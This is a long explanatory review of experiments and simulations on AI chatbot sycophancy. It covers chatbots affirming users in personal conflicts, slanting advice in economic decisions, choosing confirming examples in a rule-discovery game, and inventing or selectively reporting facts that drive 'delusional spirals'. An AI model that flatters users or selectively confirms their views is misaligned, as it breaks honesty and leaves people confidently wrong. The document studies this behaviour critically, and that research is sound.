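The forum isn't especially harsh overall. In *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021), comments that cleared the poster outnumbered those that blamed only the poster by almost two to one (717,006 to 372,850). But a top comment can hide a lot of disagreement. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), Chen, Shin and colleagues collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 of the forum's dilemmas and found that the level of agreement varied widely, although they had deliberately included many divisive cases. If a quarter of commenters had sided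 with the posters whom Cheng and colleagues studied, the fairer comparison would be 51% for the models against 25% for the commenters, and the models would still look lenient, but less so.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter that *Science* published in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but questions their choice of human baselines. Highly rated comments from strangers may not reflect how people respond in real relationships, and "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically", according to an extract in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026). The wedding guest's sister might well tell them they did nothing wrong, to cheer them up or avoid an argument.

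Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the chatbot's role. Users treat the same chatbot as an adviser, editor, assistant and neutral outsider, and these roles call for different amounts of agreement. The researchers chose judges with no stake in the conflict because people often see AI as neutral. They got similar results with online crowdworkers in place of Reddit users, which makes it less likely that one forum's norms explain the gap. They concede that nobody yet knows whether people close to the user would agree more or less than these strangers did.

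This objection is stronger against the prevalence figures than against the experiments. The live chat didn't use Reddit's verdicts, and the chatbot's stance would influence people even if their friends flattered them just as much. But the baseline matters for judging whether chatbots leave people worse off, since someone who doesn't ask a chatbot may ask a sister. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, human advisers affirmed people's plans much less often than the chatbot did, but those advisers were strangers too.

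### When agreement is warranted

Suppose the guest had woken up with a fever, phoned the friend that morning and found someone else to give the reading, but still felt guilty two months later. Telling them that they had done nothing wrong would be accurate, and it might be the most useful thing they could hear. The same reassurance would be unwarranted in the original case, but a chatbot that had learned to challenge everyone would wrongly withhold it here.

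A chatbot can't tell these cases apart if the user leaves out the details. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that it could ask questions before validating the user's view, or include several perspectives in its reply. In the wedding case, it could ask whether the friend had been counting on the guest for anything, which would bring up the reading.

Telling users how much other people disagree might also help, but it wouldn't always make them less confident. When Chen, Shin and colleagues showed people how Reddit users had divided over a dilemma, 15.9% changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% of those who didn't see this. But among people who weren't already fully confident, seeing the split also raised the share who became more confident, from 8.6% to 25.9%. This was more likely when fewer of the Reddit users disagreed with them.

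A chatbot can sympathize with how someone feels without approving of what they did. It can acknowledge that the guest was exhausted and still say that the friend deserves an apology. Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic, and people do value the comfort. In another study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 391 people rated an agreeing chatbot well above a neutral one for emotional support and recognition of their strengths, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. In the live chat, the disapproving version also had instructions to acknowledge people's feelings, and those who talked to it were more willing to make amends, even though they liked it less.

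## How users allow for a chatbot that takes their side

A user who expects a chatbot to take their side can allow for that, much as an employer discounts the praise in a reference from a candidate's friend but may still learn useful facts from it. If users do this well, a sycophantic chatbot could inform them without pushing them further toward what they already favored. The economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, with a comparison group that decided without a chatbot.

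### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, 1,510 US adults each made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. Conlon and Schwardmann took the set from an earlier study of economic choices, so they could not pick tasks to suit a particular result. Some tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, had a right answer. Others, such as splitting $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, depended on the person's preferences or values. Most of the 30 tasks could affect what participants or other people were paid.

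Participants read about each decision and clicked one of two buttons to show which way they were leaning. In about a third of cases they then decided straight away. In the rest they first chatted for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, which had been given one of two sets of instructions. The ordinary set told the chatbot to have a friendly conversation and keep its replies short. The more sycophantic set added one sentence telling it to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Each chat began with a pre-written message that described the task and stated the participant's leaning, and only 14% of participants edited it.

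One task was the dictator game, in which a person has $3 and decides how much to send to a stranger. The researchers double whatever the person sends, but there is a 10% chance the money is lost. The two buttons were "Send little or nothing" and "Send a substantial amount".

Suppose that, without a chatbot, people leaning towards a substantial gift send $2.00 on average and people leaning the other way send $0.60, a gap of $1.40. If chatbot users send $1.90 and $0.75, the gap shrinks to $1.15, and choices have converged. If they send $2.10 and $0.50, the gap grows to $1.60, and choices have diverged. To combine tasks measured in different units, the researchers divided each choice by the standard deviation of choices in the no-chat group. With a standard deviation of $1.00, the first case would be a convergence of 0.25 standard deviations.

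Convergence isn't necessarily an improvement. Two people who care about strangers to different degrees may have good reason to send different amounts.

### What happened to people's choices

To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 possible points for or against the options. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, record which points came up in each of about 10,000 conversations. Its judgements matched human raters' judgements 79% of the time, while the human raters matched one another 73% of the time.

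| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much likelier it was to raise a point that favoured the user's leaning | 29 percentage points | 59 percentage points |
| Share of its points that supported the leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between choices, compared with no chat | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Change in the gap between confidence ratings, compared with no chat | −0.07 | +0.12 |

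The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, yet the two groups' choices converged by 0.22 standard deviations, with each group moving about 0.11 towards the middle. Without a chatbot, the groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the conversations narrowed the gap by about a fifth.

A smaller estimate of the convergence may be safer, because three of the 30 tasks offered only two options, and anything that makes people answer those more randomly will bring the groups closer together. When the researchers replaced those three choices with how sure people were about the better option, the convergence fell to 0.14 but remained statistically significant.

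Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of the convergence in people's choices but didn't drive them apart. The remaining change of −0.03 is indistinguishable from zero (95% interval about −0.10 to 0.04). However, after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, people with opposite leanings differed more in how sure they were about which side of a set threshold the best choice was on.

One pair of conversations shows how this could happen. In a game where three strangers could put money into a shared fund, two people said they were leaning towards contributing little. The ordinary chatbot explained to one of them that holding back was the best choice for an individual but left the group worse off, and suggested a moderate contribution. That person put in $1.61 of their $3. The more sycophantic chatbot told the other to trust their instincts, and that person put in nothing. Conlon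 and Schwardmann picked these conversations as illustrations, so they aren't evidence of how often this happened.

With the ordinary chatbot, the estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the convergence was at least marginally significant (p < 0.10) in 10 of them. Only one task, saying how much one would pay for two bags of coffee, showed divergence by that standard, and chance alone would produce one or two such results. In the eight tasks with a moral side, such as the dictator game, the estimated convergence was only 0.07, with an interval from a convergence of 0.21 to a divergence of 0.07. The difference between moral and other tasks wasn't significant either, so it is unclear whether an ordinary chatbot makes people's moral choices more alike.

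Few researchers expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked what would happen if the chatbot turned out to be sycophantic. Most (82.3%) predicted that choices would diverge, and only 10% expected at least as much convergence as the experiment found. The survey drew attention to sycophancy just before asking for the prediction, which may have made divergence seem more likely.

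### How a user could subtract the slant

In an appendix, Conlon and Schwardmann set out a simple theory of how slanted advice can bring people closer together. Two users have different initial answers to the same question, and the chatbot has its own evidence about the best answer. It slants its report of that evidence, shifting its suggestion upwards for the user with the higher initial answer and downwards for the user with the lower one.

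A user who expects this first subtracts the expected slant. They then average what remains with their own initial answer, as in the judge-advisor experiment. If *w* is the weight on the corrected advice, a user who leans up ends at:

final = *w* × (advice − expected slant) + (1 − *w*) × initial

A user who leans down adds the expected slant instead of subtracting it. The weight is larger when users are less sure of their own answers, when the chatbot's evidence is more accurate and when its slant is more predictable. Taking one user's final answer from the other's gives the change in the gap:

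change in gap = *w* × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − initial gap]

Suppose one user thinks the right gift in the dictator game is $2.00 and another thinks it is $1.00, so they start $1.00 apart. The chatbot's evidence points to $1.60, and *w* is 0.5.

| Slant | Chatbot suggests | Users correct this to | Users send | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 cents, and users expect 30 | $1.90 and $1.30 | $1.60 and $1.60 | $1.80 and $1.30 | $0.50 |
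| 30 cents, and users expect none | $1.90 and $1.30 | $1.90 and $1.30 | $1.95 and $1.15 | $0.80 |
| 60 cents, and users expect 30 | $2.20 and $1.00 | $1.90 and $1.30 | $1.95 and $1.15 | $0.80 |
| 90 cents, and users expect 30 | $2.50 and $0.70 | $2.20 and $1.00 | $2.10 and $1.00 | $1.10 |

When both users expect the full slant, they correct for it, work out the $1.60, and move towards it. Naive users, who expect no slant, converge less, as do users who underestimate the slant. Choices diverge only when the unexpected part of the slant is more than 50 cents, half the initial gap in this example.

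This fits the experiment well. If participants were used to chatbots like the ordinary one, they would have corrected for most of its slant. They would not have expected the extra slant, which would have been large enough to cancel the convergence but not to reverse it.

The theory makes the correction look easier than it is, though. Much of the slant in the experiment came from which points the chatbot raised and which it left out. Subtracting 30 cents is easy, but a user who suspects that the chatbot has left out an argument still has to work out what it was. The theory also assumes that one answer is best for both users, which makes sense for a tax bill but less so for a gift.

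### Other explanations for the convergence

Choices might converge simply because chatting gives people time to reconsider. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that choices converged more when chats were longer or when the chatbot asked more questions. But nearly all the chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes, so this was a weak test of the effect of time. The no-chat group also had no pause of similar length before deciding.

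In the ordinary conversations, an extra point against a user's leaning was not associated with a larger change than an extra supporting point. This does not support another possible explanation, that opposing arguments carry more weight because the user hasn't thought of them. The researchers also checked whether validation made criticism easier to accept, but opposing points and facts were no more strongly linked to convergence when the chatbot had also offered more support.

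About a tenth of the experts had predicted that flattery would backfire by making users suspicious. If it had, the more sycophantic chatbot should have produced more convergence, but it produced less. Random answering is also unlikely to explain the results on most tasks, because people who used the ordinary chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller on questions with a right answer.

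The best-supported explanation is that the chatbot gave people useful information. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and, on questions with a right answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. The share of supporting points predicted convergence better than how agreeable or flattering the chatbot sounded. These are correlations within the experiment, so they don't prove that the information caused the convergence.

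### Whether users really expect the slant

Useful information could bring users' choices together even if they don't correct for slant, and the evidence that they do correct for it is more indirect. With the ordinary chatbot, the choices of people who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for those who used it less. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that frequent users have learned how slanted chatbots are. But these users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight. In the theory, giving advice more weight also increases convergence when users expect the slant.

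Some users know about sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who blamed sycophancy on training that rewards agreeable answers, or on companies trying to keep them engaged. Some had stopped using AI for emotional matters. These people had already noticed the behaviour, so their comments don't show how many other users have.

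In theory, knowing that a chatbot tends to take their side should help users allow for it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse how even a rational user can go wrong by assuming that a chatbot chooses its evidence impartially. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users who knew that their chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how sycophantic it was. These users came to hold false beliefs much less often than users who suspected nothing, but some still did.

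The difference from Conlon and Schwardmann's theory arises partly because the theory describes averages. Its users know the typical slant and allow for it correctly on average, but an individual user's chatbot may be more slanted than that user expects. Users may find it easier to allow for a very sycophantic chatbot than a moderately sycophantic one, because in the simulation users of the very sycophantic chatbot noticed the problem quickly.

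The best test of this in personal conflicts is the warning-label experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues. If people discounted a chatbot's agreement as the theory describes, warning them about sycophancy should have made them discount it more. The warning lowered their trust, so it was probably news to some of them, but it didn't reliably change how right they felt.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that the warning changed people's opinion of the chatbot but not their feeling of being understood, which stayed about the same. They also note that people often accept that others are prone to a bias but doubt that they are themselves. Another, simpler problem may be that "It may agree with you" gives no indication of how much, so even a user who believed the warning wouldn't know how much to discount the chatbot's agreement.

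### Whether companies will make chatbots more sycophantic

If users have adjusted to today's chatbots, a more sycophantic generation could mislead them. To check whether chatbots were becoming more sycophantic, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other language models from 17 companies, including models behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Every model gave more supporting points than opposing ones. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the other version. Sycophancy showed no upward trend after 2024.

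This covers only a model's first reply to a message about an economic task, and sycophancy may grow over a longer exchange. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used two weeks of interaction by 38 people and found that models can mirror their users more as conversations go on. A user who has learned to allow for sycophancy in a chatbot's first reply may therefore make too little allowance for it later, particularly if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations.

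Users in the experiment rated the more sycophantic chatbot very slightly worse than the ordinary one. On five-point scales, they found it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, from an average of 65%, though this difference was only marginally significant.

In other experiments, though, people seemed to prefer a chatbot that agreed with them. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to such a chatbot. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeing one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

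These studies compared an agreeable chatbot with one that was less affirming than an ordinary chatbot. Cheng and colleagues used a disapproving chatbot. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues created a neutral one by taking ordinary replies and then removing any validating language. People may prefer an ordinary amount of agreement to very little without wanting more than the ordinary amount.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. In one study, 200 people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. In another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated the sycophantic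 versions no higher than the one with no special instructions, although with about 50 people per version, the studies could have missed a modest preference.

The accurate version also changed its answers less under pressure. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer on factual questions, its accuracy was 82%, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic one. Satisfaction ratings alone would have given a company little reason to choose the accurate version and no clear reason to choose the most sycophantic one.

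Companies may have other reasons to make their chatbots sycophantic. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, consider a company that gains nothing from agreement but wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving some answers towards what users already believe. Users who check only what surprises them could therefore encourage sycophancy without wanting it.

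Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people turn to chatbots mainly for decisions where they are easily misled, which would also make sycophancy more harmful. Asked which tasks they would rather discuss with a chatbot, people favoured complex tasks and those with a right answer, and were less keen on moral ones. The ordinary chatbot produced about the same convergence whether or not people had wanted to use it for that task.

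### Why personal conflicts gave a different result

Much of the apparent conflict with Cheng and colleagues arises because their study had no group that went without a chatbot. If Conlon and Schwardmann had also compared only their two chatbots, they would have found that extra sycophancy left people with opposite leanings 0.18 standard deviations further apart (−0.03 minus −0.22, calculated before rounding). Both experiments therefore found that more agreement from a chatbot moves people towards their own side.

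The chatbots in the two studies also differed in how much they said about the other side. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 38% of the ordinary chatbot's points went against the user's leaning, as did 23% of the more sycophantic version's. The agreeing chatbot in the live chats by Cheng and colleagues rarely discussed the other person's side, so users who discounted its praise would have had little else to learn from.

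A chatbot also has less information of its own about a quarrel. In the economic tasks, the researchers had written the opening description, so users could leave out an awkward detail only by editing the text. The chatbot could also add facts or do the arithmetic. With a quarrel, it has only the user's account, and allowing for its slant won't restore what the user left out, such as the reading the wedding guest had promised to give.

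The choice of measure may matter almost as much. Conlon and Schwardmann mostly recorded choices, often for real money, while Cheng and colleagues asked how right people felt and whether they intended to make amends. Extra sycophancy didn't make people's choices diverge, but it did make their confidence diverge, and feeling in the right is closer to confidence than to a choice. A chatbot might therefore leave the wedding guest surer that they did nothing wrong without changing whether they apologise. But the ordinary chatbot didn't make confidence diverge, so this can't explain the whole difference.

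Self-image is another plausible explanation. Admitting to having hurt a friend reflects more on someone's character than misjudging a tax bill does. To discount the chatbot's approval, the guest would have to give up a verdict they hoped was true. Cheng and colleagues used relatively low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people, so the effect doesn't seem to need a serious quarrel. The weak result for moral tasks would fit this explanation, but sending a stranger a dollar or two is a poor substitute for a dispute with a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's views when identity is at stake.

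Chat length explains little of the difference between these two experiments. Participants sent an average of between four and five messages in one and eight in the other, both in a single sitting. Length may matter more over months of use, if chatbots become more sycophantic as they learn about their users. In the three-week study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the agreeing chatbot, but at the end they were no less intellectually humble than people who had used the neutral one.

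### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would combine the two designs. People with a current conflict would first say whether they were leaning towards apologising. The researchers would then randomly assign them to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or no chatbot. Those without a chatbot would spend the same amount of time writing about the conflict. For half of the chatbot users, the researchers would also give the chatbot the other person's account. Afterwards, all participants would rate how right they felt, and the researchers would later ask the other person in each conflict whether they had received an apology.

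If the comparison group explains most of the conflict, the ordinary chatbot should bring the two leanings closer together here too. If self-image keeps people from discounting the slant, the leanings should move apart even when the chatbot has heard both sides. If the problem is missing information, the leanings should converge again once the chatbot has heard the second account. Asking people beforehand how much they expected the chatbot to side with them would directly test the theory that they discount its slant.

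Such a study would need many participants. Conlon and Schwardmann got ten decisions from each participant, but few people have ten current disputes to discuss. With one decision per person and half the participants leaning each way, the study would need about 2,300 people for an 80% chance of detecting a convergence of 0.2 standard deviations between just two of the groups.

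## How a conversation can raise confidence without adding evidence

In Conlon and Schwardmann's theory, users who expect a chatbot to take their side can correct for it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University analyse what happens when users don't expect it. A chatbot can make someone more confident in what they already think by choosing examples that fit it, even if every example is true.

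Suppose the wedding guest tells the chatbot that the friend has probably been curt because of a stressful new job. The chatbot replies that new jobs leave people tired, that stressed people write shorter messages, and that many people neglect their friends in the first few months. All of this is true, but it would be equally true if the friend were hurt about the reading. The chatbot brought it up because the guest had mentioned the job. A guest who counts these as three separate reasons becomes more confident without learning anything about the friend.

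### A worked example

Suppose someone is trying to work out which of two rules produces sets of three numbers, or triples. Rule A allows 10 triples, and rule B allows the same 10 and 90 more. The person thinks the rules are equally likely, but B is the true one.

The person says they suspect A, and the chatbot shows them one of the 10 triples that fit A. They assume that the true rule produced it. If A were true, that triple would have a 1 in 10 chance of coming up, and if B were true, 1 in 100. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives:

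belief in A = (0.5 × 1/10) / (0.5 × 1/10 + 0.5 × 1/100) = 0.91

A second triple chosen in the same way raises the person's belief in A to 0.99, even though A is false. Their arithmetic is correct, but they are wrong about how the chatbot chose the triples. It would have shown them triples that fit A whichever rule was true, so someone who knew this would have stayed at 0.5.

Suppose half of a large group state A and half state B. The chatbot gives each person one triple that fits the rule they stated.

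| Rule stated | Triple shown | Share of people | Belief in A afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | one of the 10 that fit both rules | 50% | 0.91 |
| B | one of the 10 that fit both rules | 5% | 0.91 |
| B | one of the 90 that fit only B | 45% | 0 |

The average belief in A is 0.55 × 0.91, or 0.5, the same as at the start. But nearly everyone is much surer than before, and about half of them are surer of the wrong rule. If the chatbot had drawn its triples from the true rule for everyone, 90% of people would have ruled out A at once, and the average belief in A would have fallen to 0.09.

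### Why the average doesn't move

Batista and Griffiths prove in four steps that this holds for any set of hypotheses. In the proof, p(h) is the user's belief in a hypothesis *h* before the conversation, and p(d | h) is the chance of seeing an example *d* if *h* is true.

1. Users state each hypothesis as often as they believe it. If belief in A is 0.7, then 70% of users state A.
2. The chatbot draws an example that fits the stated hypothesis. Across all users, example *d* therefore turns up with a frequency of Σ p(d | h) p(h), where the sum runs over all the hypotheses.
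3. Each user applies Bayes' rule, so their new belief in *h* is p(d | h) p(h) divided by Σ p(d | h) p(h).
4. To find the average new belief, multiply each possible new belief by how often its example turns up, and add the results. The frequency from step 2 is the same as the denominator in step 3, so they cancel. What remains is p(d | h) p(h) added up over all the examples, which equals p(h), because the chances of all possible examples under *h* add up to 1.

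The true rule doesn't appear in any of these steps, so the conversation can't bring users as a group any closer to it. With an unbiased chatbot, the frequency in step 2 would depend on the truth, so the cancellation would not occur. With enough examples, users would move towards the hypothesis that best matches the truth.

If a user keeps stating the same hypothesis, they keep seeing examples that fit it, and their confidence in it approaches certainty.

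The first step matters because if people always state the hypothesis they find most likely, the average belief shifts towards whatever was already popular. If everyone started with a belief of 0.7 in A, they would all state A, see a triple that fits it and end at 0.96, whether or not A was true.

### Looking for examples that fit

People often gather evidence in a similarly one-sided way on their own. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the triple 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. They proposed other triples, learned whether each one fit, and tried to name the rule. They could guess as often as they liked within 45 minutes, according to *Failing to Falsify* (2026). Many suspected a rule such as "increasing even numbers" and tested it with triples such as 8-10-12, which fit. The actual rule was any increasing numbers, so a triple that fit their idea could not show that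 it was wrong. Participants who tried more triples that broke the rule they suspected, such as 3-5-9, found the actual rule sooner and more often.

Psychologists call the usual approach positive testing: checking cases where one's hypothesis predicts a "yes". It isn't necessarily a bias, because a positive test could have exposed the mistake if the hidden rule had been narrower than the participant's idea. Someone who suspected "any increasing numbers" when the rule was "increasing even numbers" would have discovered the error by trying 3-5-9. Positive tests are also efficient when the target is rare. A person who thinks that one fuse out of 200 controls the hall light learns more by switching off that fuse than by switching off another.

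When the hypothesis is narrower than the truth, as A was in the worked example, every positive test succeeds, and the person takes each success as support for the narrow version. Language models have the same problem in rule-discovery games. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), models that relied more on positive tests found the rule less often, though the games were designed so that such tests would rarely expose a wrong hypothesis.

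Search engines already let people do something similar. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people typed queries such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", got results that matched, and didn't notice that they had slanted the query. Unlike a search engine, which can only select from existing pages, a chatbot can write a new example to fit whatever the user has just suggested.

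### The rule-discovery experiment

To test their account, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of Wason's game with GPT-5.1. This time the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants saw 2-4-6, stated what they thought the rule was and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The chatbot then showed them another triple, and they repeated the process until they had given three answers. The median participant took just over five minutes.

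Participants couldn't propose triples, so what they learned depended on which triples the chatbot showed them. One version showed triples that fit the participant's idea, such as 8-10-12 if they suggested "increases by 2". Another showed triples that contradicted the idea, such as 2-8-14. A third worked through a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the participant had said. The default version had instructions to run the game but none about which triples to show.

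| Chatbot's triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Contradicted the participant's idea | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Fit the participant's idea | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. Batista and Griffiths hadn't planned this comparison, but the gap of 23.6 percentage points (95% interval 13 to 34) is too large to attribute to chance.

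The evidence for the other differences in discovery is weaker. Triples that fit people's ideas led to fewer discoveries than triples that contradicted them, as predicted, but the 5.7-point difference wasn't statistically significant. The default chatbot did 8.2 points worse than the contradicting one. That difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone, and the two-sided 95% interval just includes zero.

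Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default chatbot was equivalent to the one that fit its triples to people's ideas. For discovery, they treated the two as equivalent if the rates differed by less than 11.9 percentage points. That margin is wide, given that only 5.9% of the default group, about six people, found the rule. The two chatbots may well have had similar effects, but the experiment was too small to establish this very precisely.

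Confidence changed much more clearly, rising by 9.5 points among people whose triples fit their ideas and falling by 20.6 among those whose triples contradicted them. Among people who never found the rule, it rose by 10.5 points in the first group and fell by 15.8 in the second. These people were wrong throughout, so the groups differed only in whether the chatbot had given them reason to notice that.

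Confidence rose by only 5.4 points with the default chatbot, but people were already too confident. In the random group, confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points, so it must have started at about 57 or higher. Everyone saw the same first triple, so the default group probably started at a similar level and finished above 60, though only about one in 17 of them had the right answer.

### Dropout and other explanations

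In the random group, 16.1% of people never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose triples fit their ideas. People may have quit because the random triples confused or annoyed them. If so, the random group's discovery rate is too high, because the people most likely to fail had left. But even if 16% of the group gave no final answer and all of them would have failed, the rate would drop only to about 25%, still four times the default chatbot's.

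Surprisingly, random triples worked about twice as well as triples chosen to contradict people. A likely reason is that contradicting one idea doesn't rule out similar ones. Someone who sees 2-8-14 after guessing "increases by 2" may move to "increasing even numbers", which is also wrong. A random triple such as 30-12-48 rules out both. This supports the idea that users need examples chosen independently of what they think, and that a chatbot that automatically disagrees with them is a poor substitute.

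A fifth version of the chatbot had instructions to validate people enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, with no guidance on which triples to show. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, twice the default chatbot's rate, though with about 100 people in each group the difference could easily be due to chance. This result doesn't suggest that praise itself stopped people from finding the rule.

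The experiment can't show why the default chatbot's triples were so unhelpful. The chatbot may have been going along with the participant's guess, reading it as a request to check it, or simply continuing an obvious pattern. After 2-4-6, 8-10-12 is a natural choice even for a program that ignores the guess. All three behaviors would mislead people in the same way, but training a chatbot to be less agreeable would fix the problem only if the chatbot was going along with the guess.

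A game about even numbers also has low stakes, and people have no settled views about it. Batista and Griffiths think the effect could be weaker on political or social questions, where beliefs are harder to shift, or stronger, because developers train models to avoid giving offence on such subjects.

### Whether a rational user can be talked into a false belief

The user in this account never suspects the chatbot. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra and colleagues simulated longer conversations to test whether suspicion would protect the user. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who always updates by Bayes' rule and doesn't care which answer is true.

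The question has two possible answers, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and the user starts by giving each a 50% chance of being true. Each of the 100 rounds has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer as often as they believe it.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts, such as whether a new study found a link between vaccines and autism and whether a child had a severe reaction to a flu shot. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
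3. With a probability called π, the chatbot gives the reply that best supports the user's opinion, inventing a fact if it needs to. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates their belief.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

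Trusting users almost never spiralled when π was 0, but half of them did when π was 1. This was because the replies carried no information about the truth, and the outcome depended on which opinion the user happened to voice first. Even a chatbot with a π of 0.1 caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one.

A chatbot that invented claims at random also misled users, but at every level it did so less often than a sycophantic one. This is because a user of the sycophantic chatbot who becomes slightly surer of the false answer states it more often, which prompts more support for it and makes them surer still. Random inventions don't depend on the user's opinion, so they don't create this feedback loop.

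### Limiting the chatbot to true statements

Stopping the chatbot from inventing facts reduced the number of spirals in the simulation, but trusting users still spiralled more often as sycophancy increased, even when π was only 0.1.

In the simulation, any one fact has a 40% chance of pointing to the false answer. But a fully sycophantic chatbot can choose between two facts each round, and the chance that at least one supports the false answer is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. As long as the user keeps stating the false answer, the chatbot can therefore truthfully support it in 64% of rounds, although most facts point the other way. Each supporting fact multiplies the user's odds on the false answer by 1.5, and each opposing fact divides them by 1.5. Once the user has heard 12 more supporting facts than opposing ones, all of them true, they are more than 99% sure of the false answer.

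A real chatbot usually has far more than two facts to choose from. With five facts, the chance that at least one supports the false answer would be 92%.

### Warning the user

The other remedy is to tell users that the chatbot may be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who fully understood how the chatbot picks its replies, except for the value of π, which they had to work out from its behaviour while also trying to answer the original question. Spirals became much rarer, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5, users realised the chatbot was sycophantic and stopped learning from it, which left them unsure of the answer but not deluded.

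When the two remedies were combined, the informed users, oddly, spiraled more often with a chatbot restricted to the truth than with one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths leave fewer signs of sycophancy for the user to detect.

They compare this with a result that economists call Bayesian persuasion. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. With no evidence, the judge convicts nobody. Now a prosecutor orders a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The test incriminates 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, so the judge convicts all of them, even though the judge knows exactly how the test works. The judge's belief in guilt still averages 30% across all defendants, but it now reaches the threshold for conviction in 60%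 of cases instead of none.

Informed users can still spiral, but their risk is small. Probability theory implies that a user who starts at 50% confidence, updates by Bayes' rule and understands how the chatbot works will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the user considered possible. For trusting users the rate can reach 1 in 2, so the warning removes most of the danger in the simulation. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very low rate matters when a billion people use chatbots.

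The bigger doubt is whether a warning could help real people as much. The simulated users knew exactly how the chatbot chose its replies and kept a perfect record of them. People learned far less from the warning labels that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested.

The simulation may also overstate the danger in other ways. Its user hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, whereas a person with doubts about vaccines can also ask a doctor. Chandra and colleagues cite a test of chatbots on mathematics and medicine as evidence that π is between 50% and 70%. But Iyer explains that the test's overall rate of 58% includes cases where the model changed its answer to agree with a user who was right. According to Batista and Griffiths, the models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases.

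### Political attitudes and self-ratings

People usually have firm political opinions before a conversation starts. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people, on how a chatbot's agreement affects such opinions. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and rated both again. Depending on the group, the chatbot affirmed their view, challenged it or had no special instructions. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

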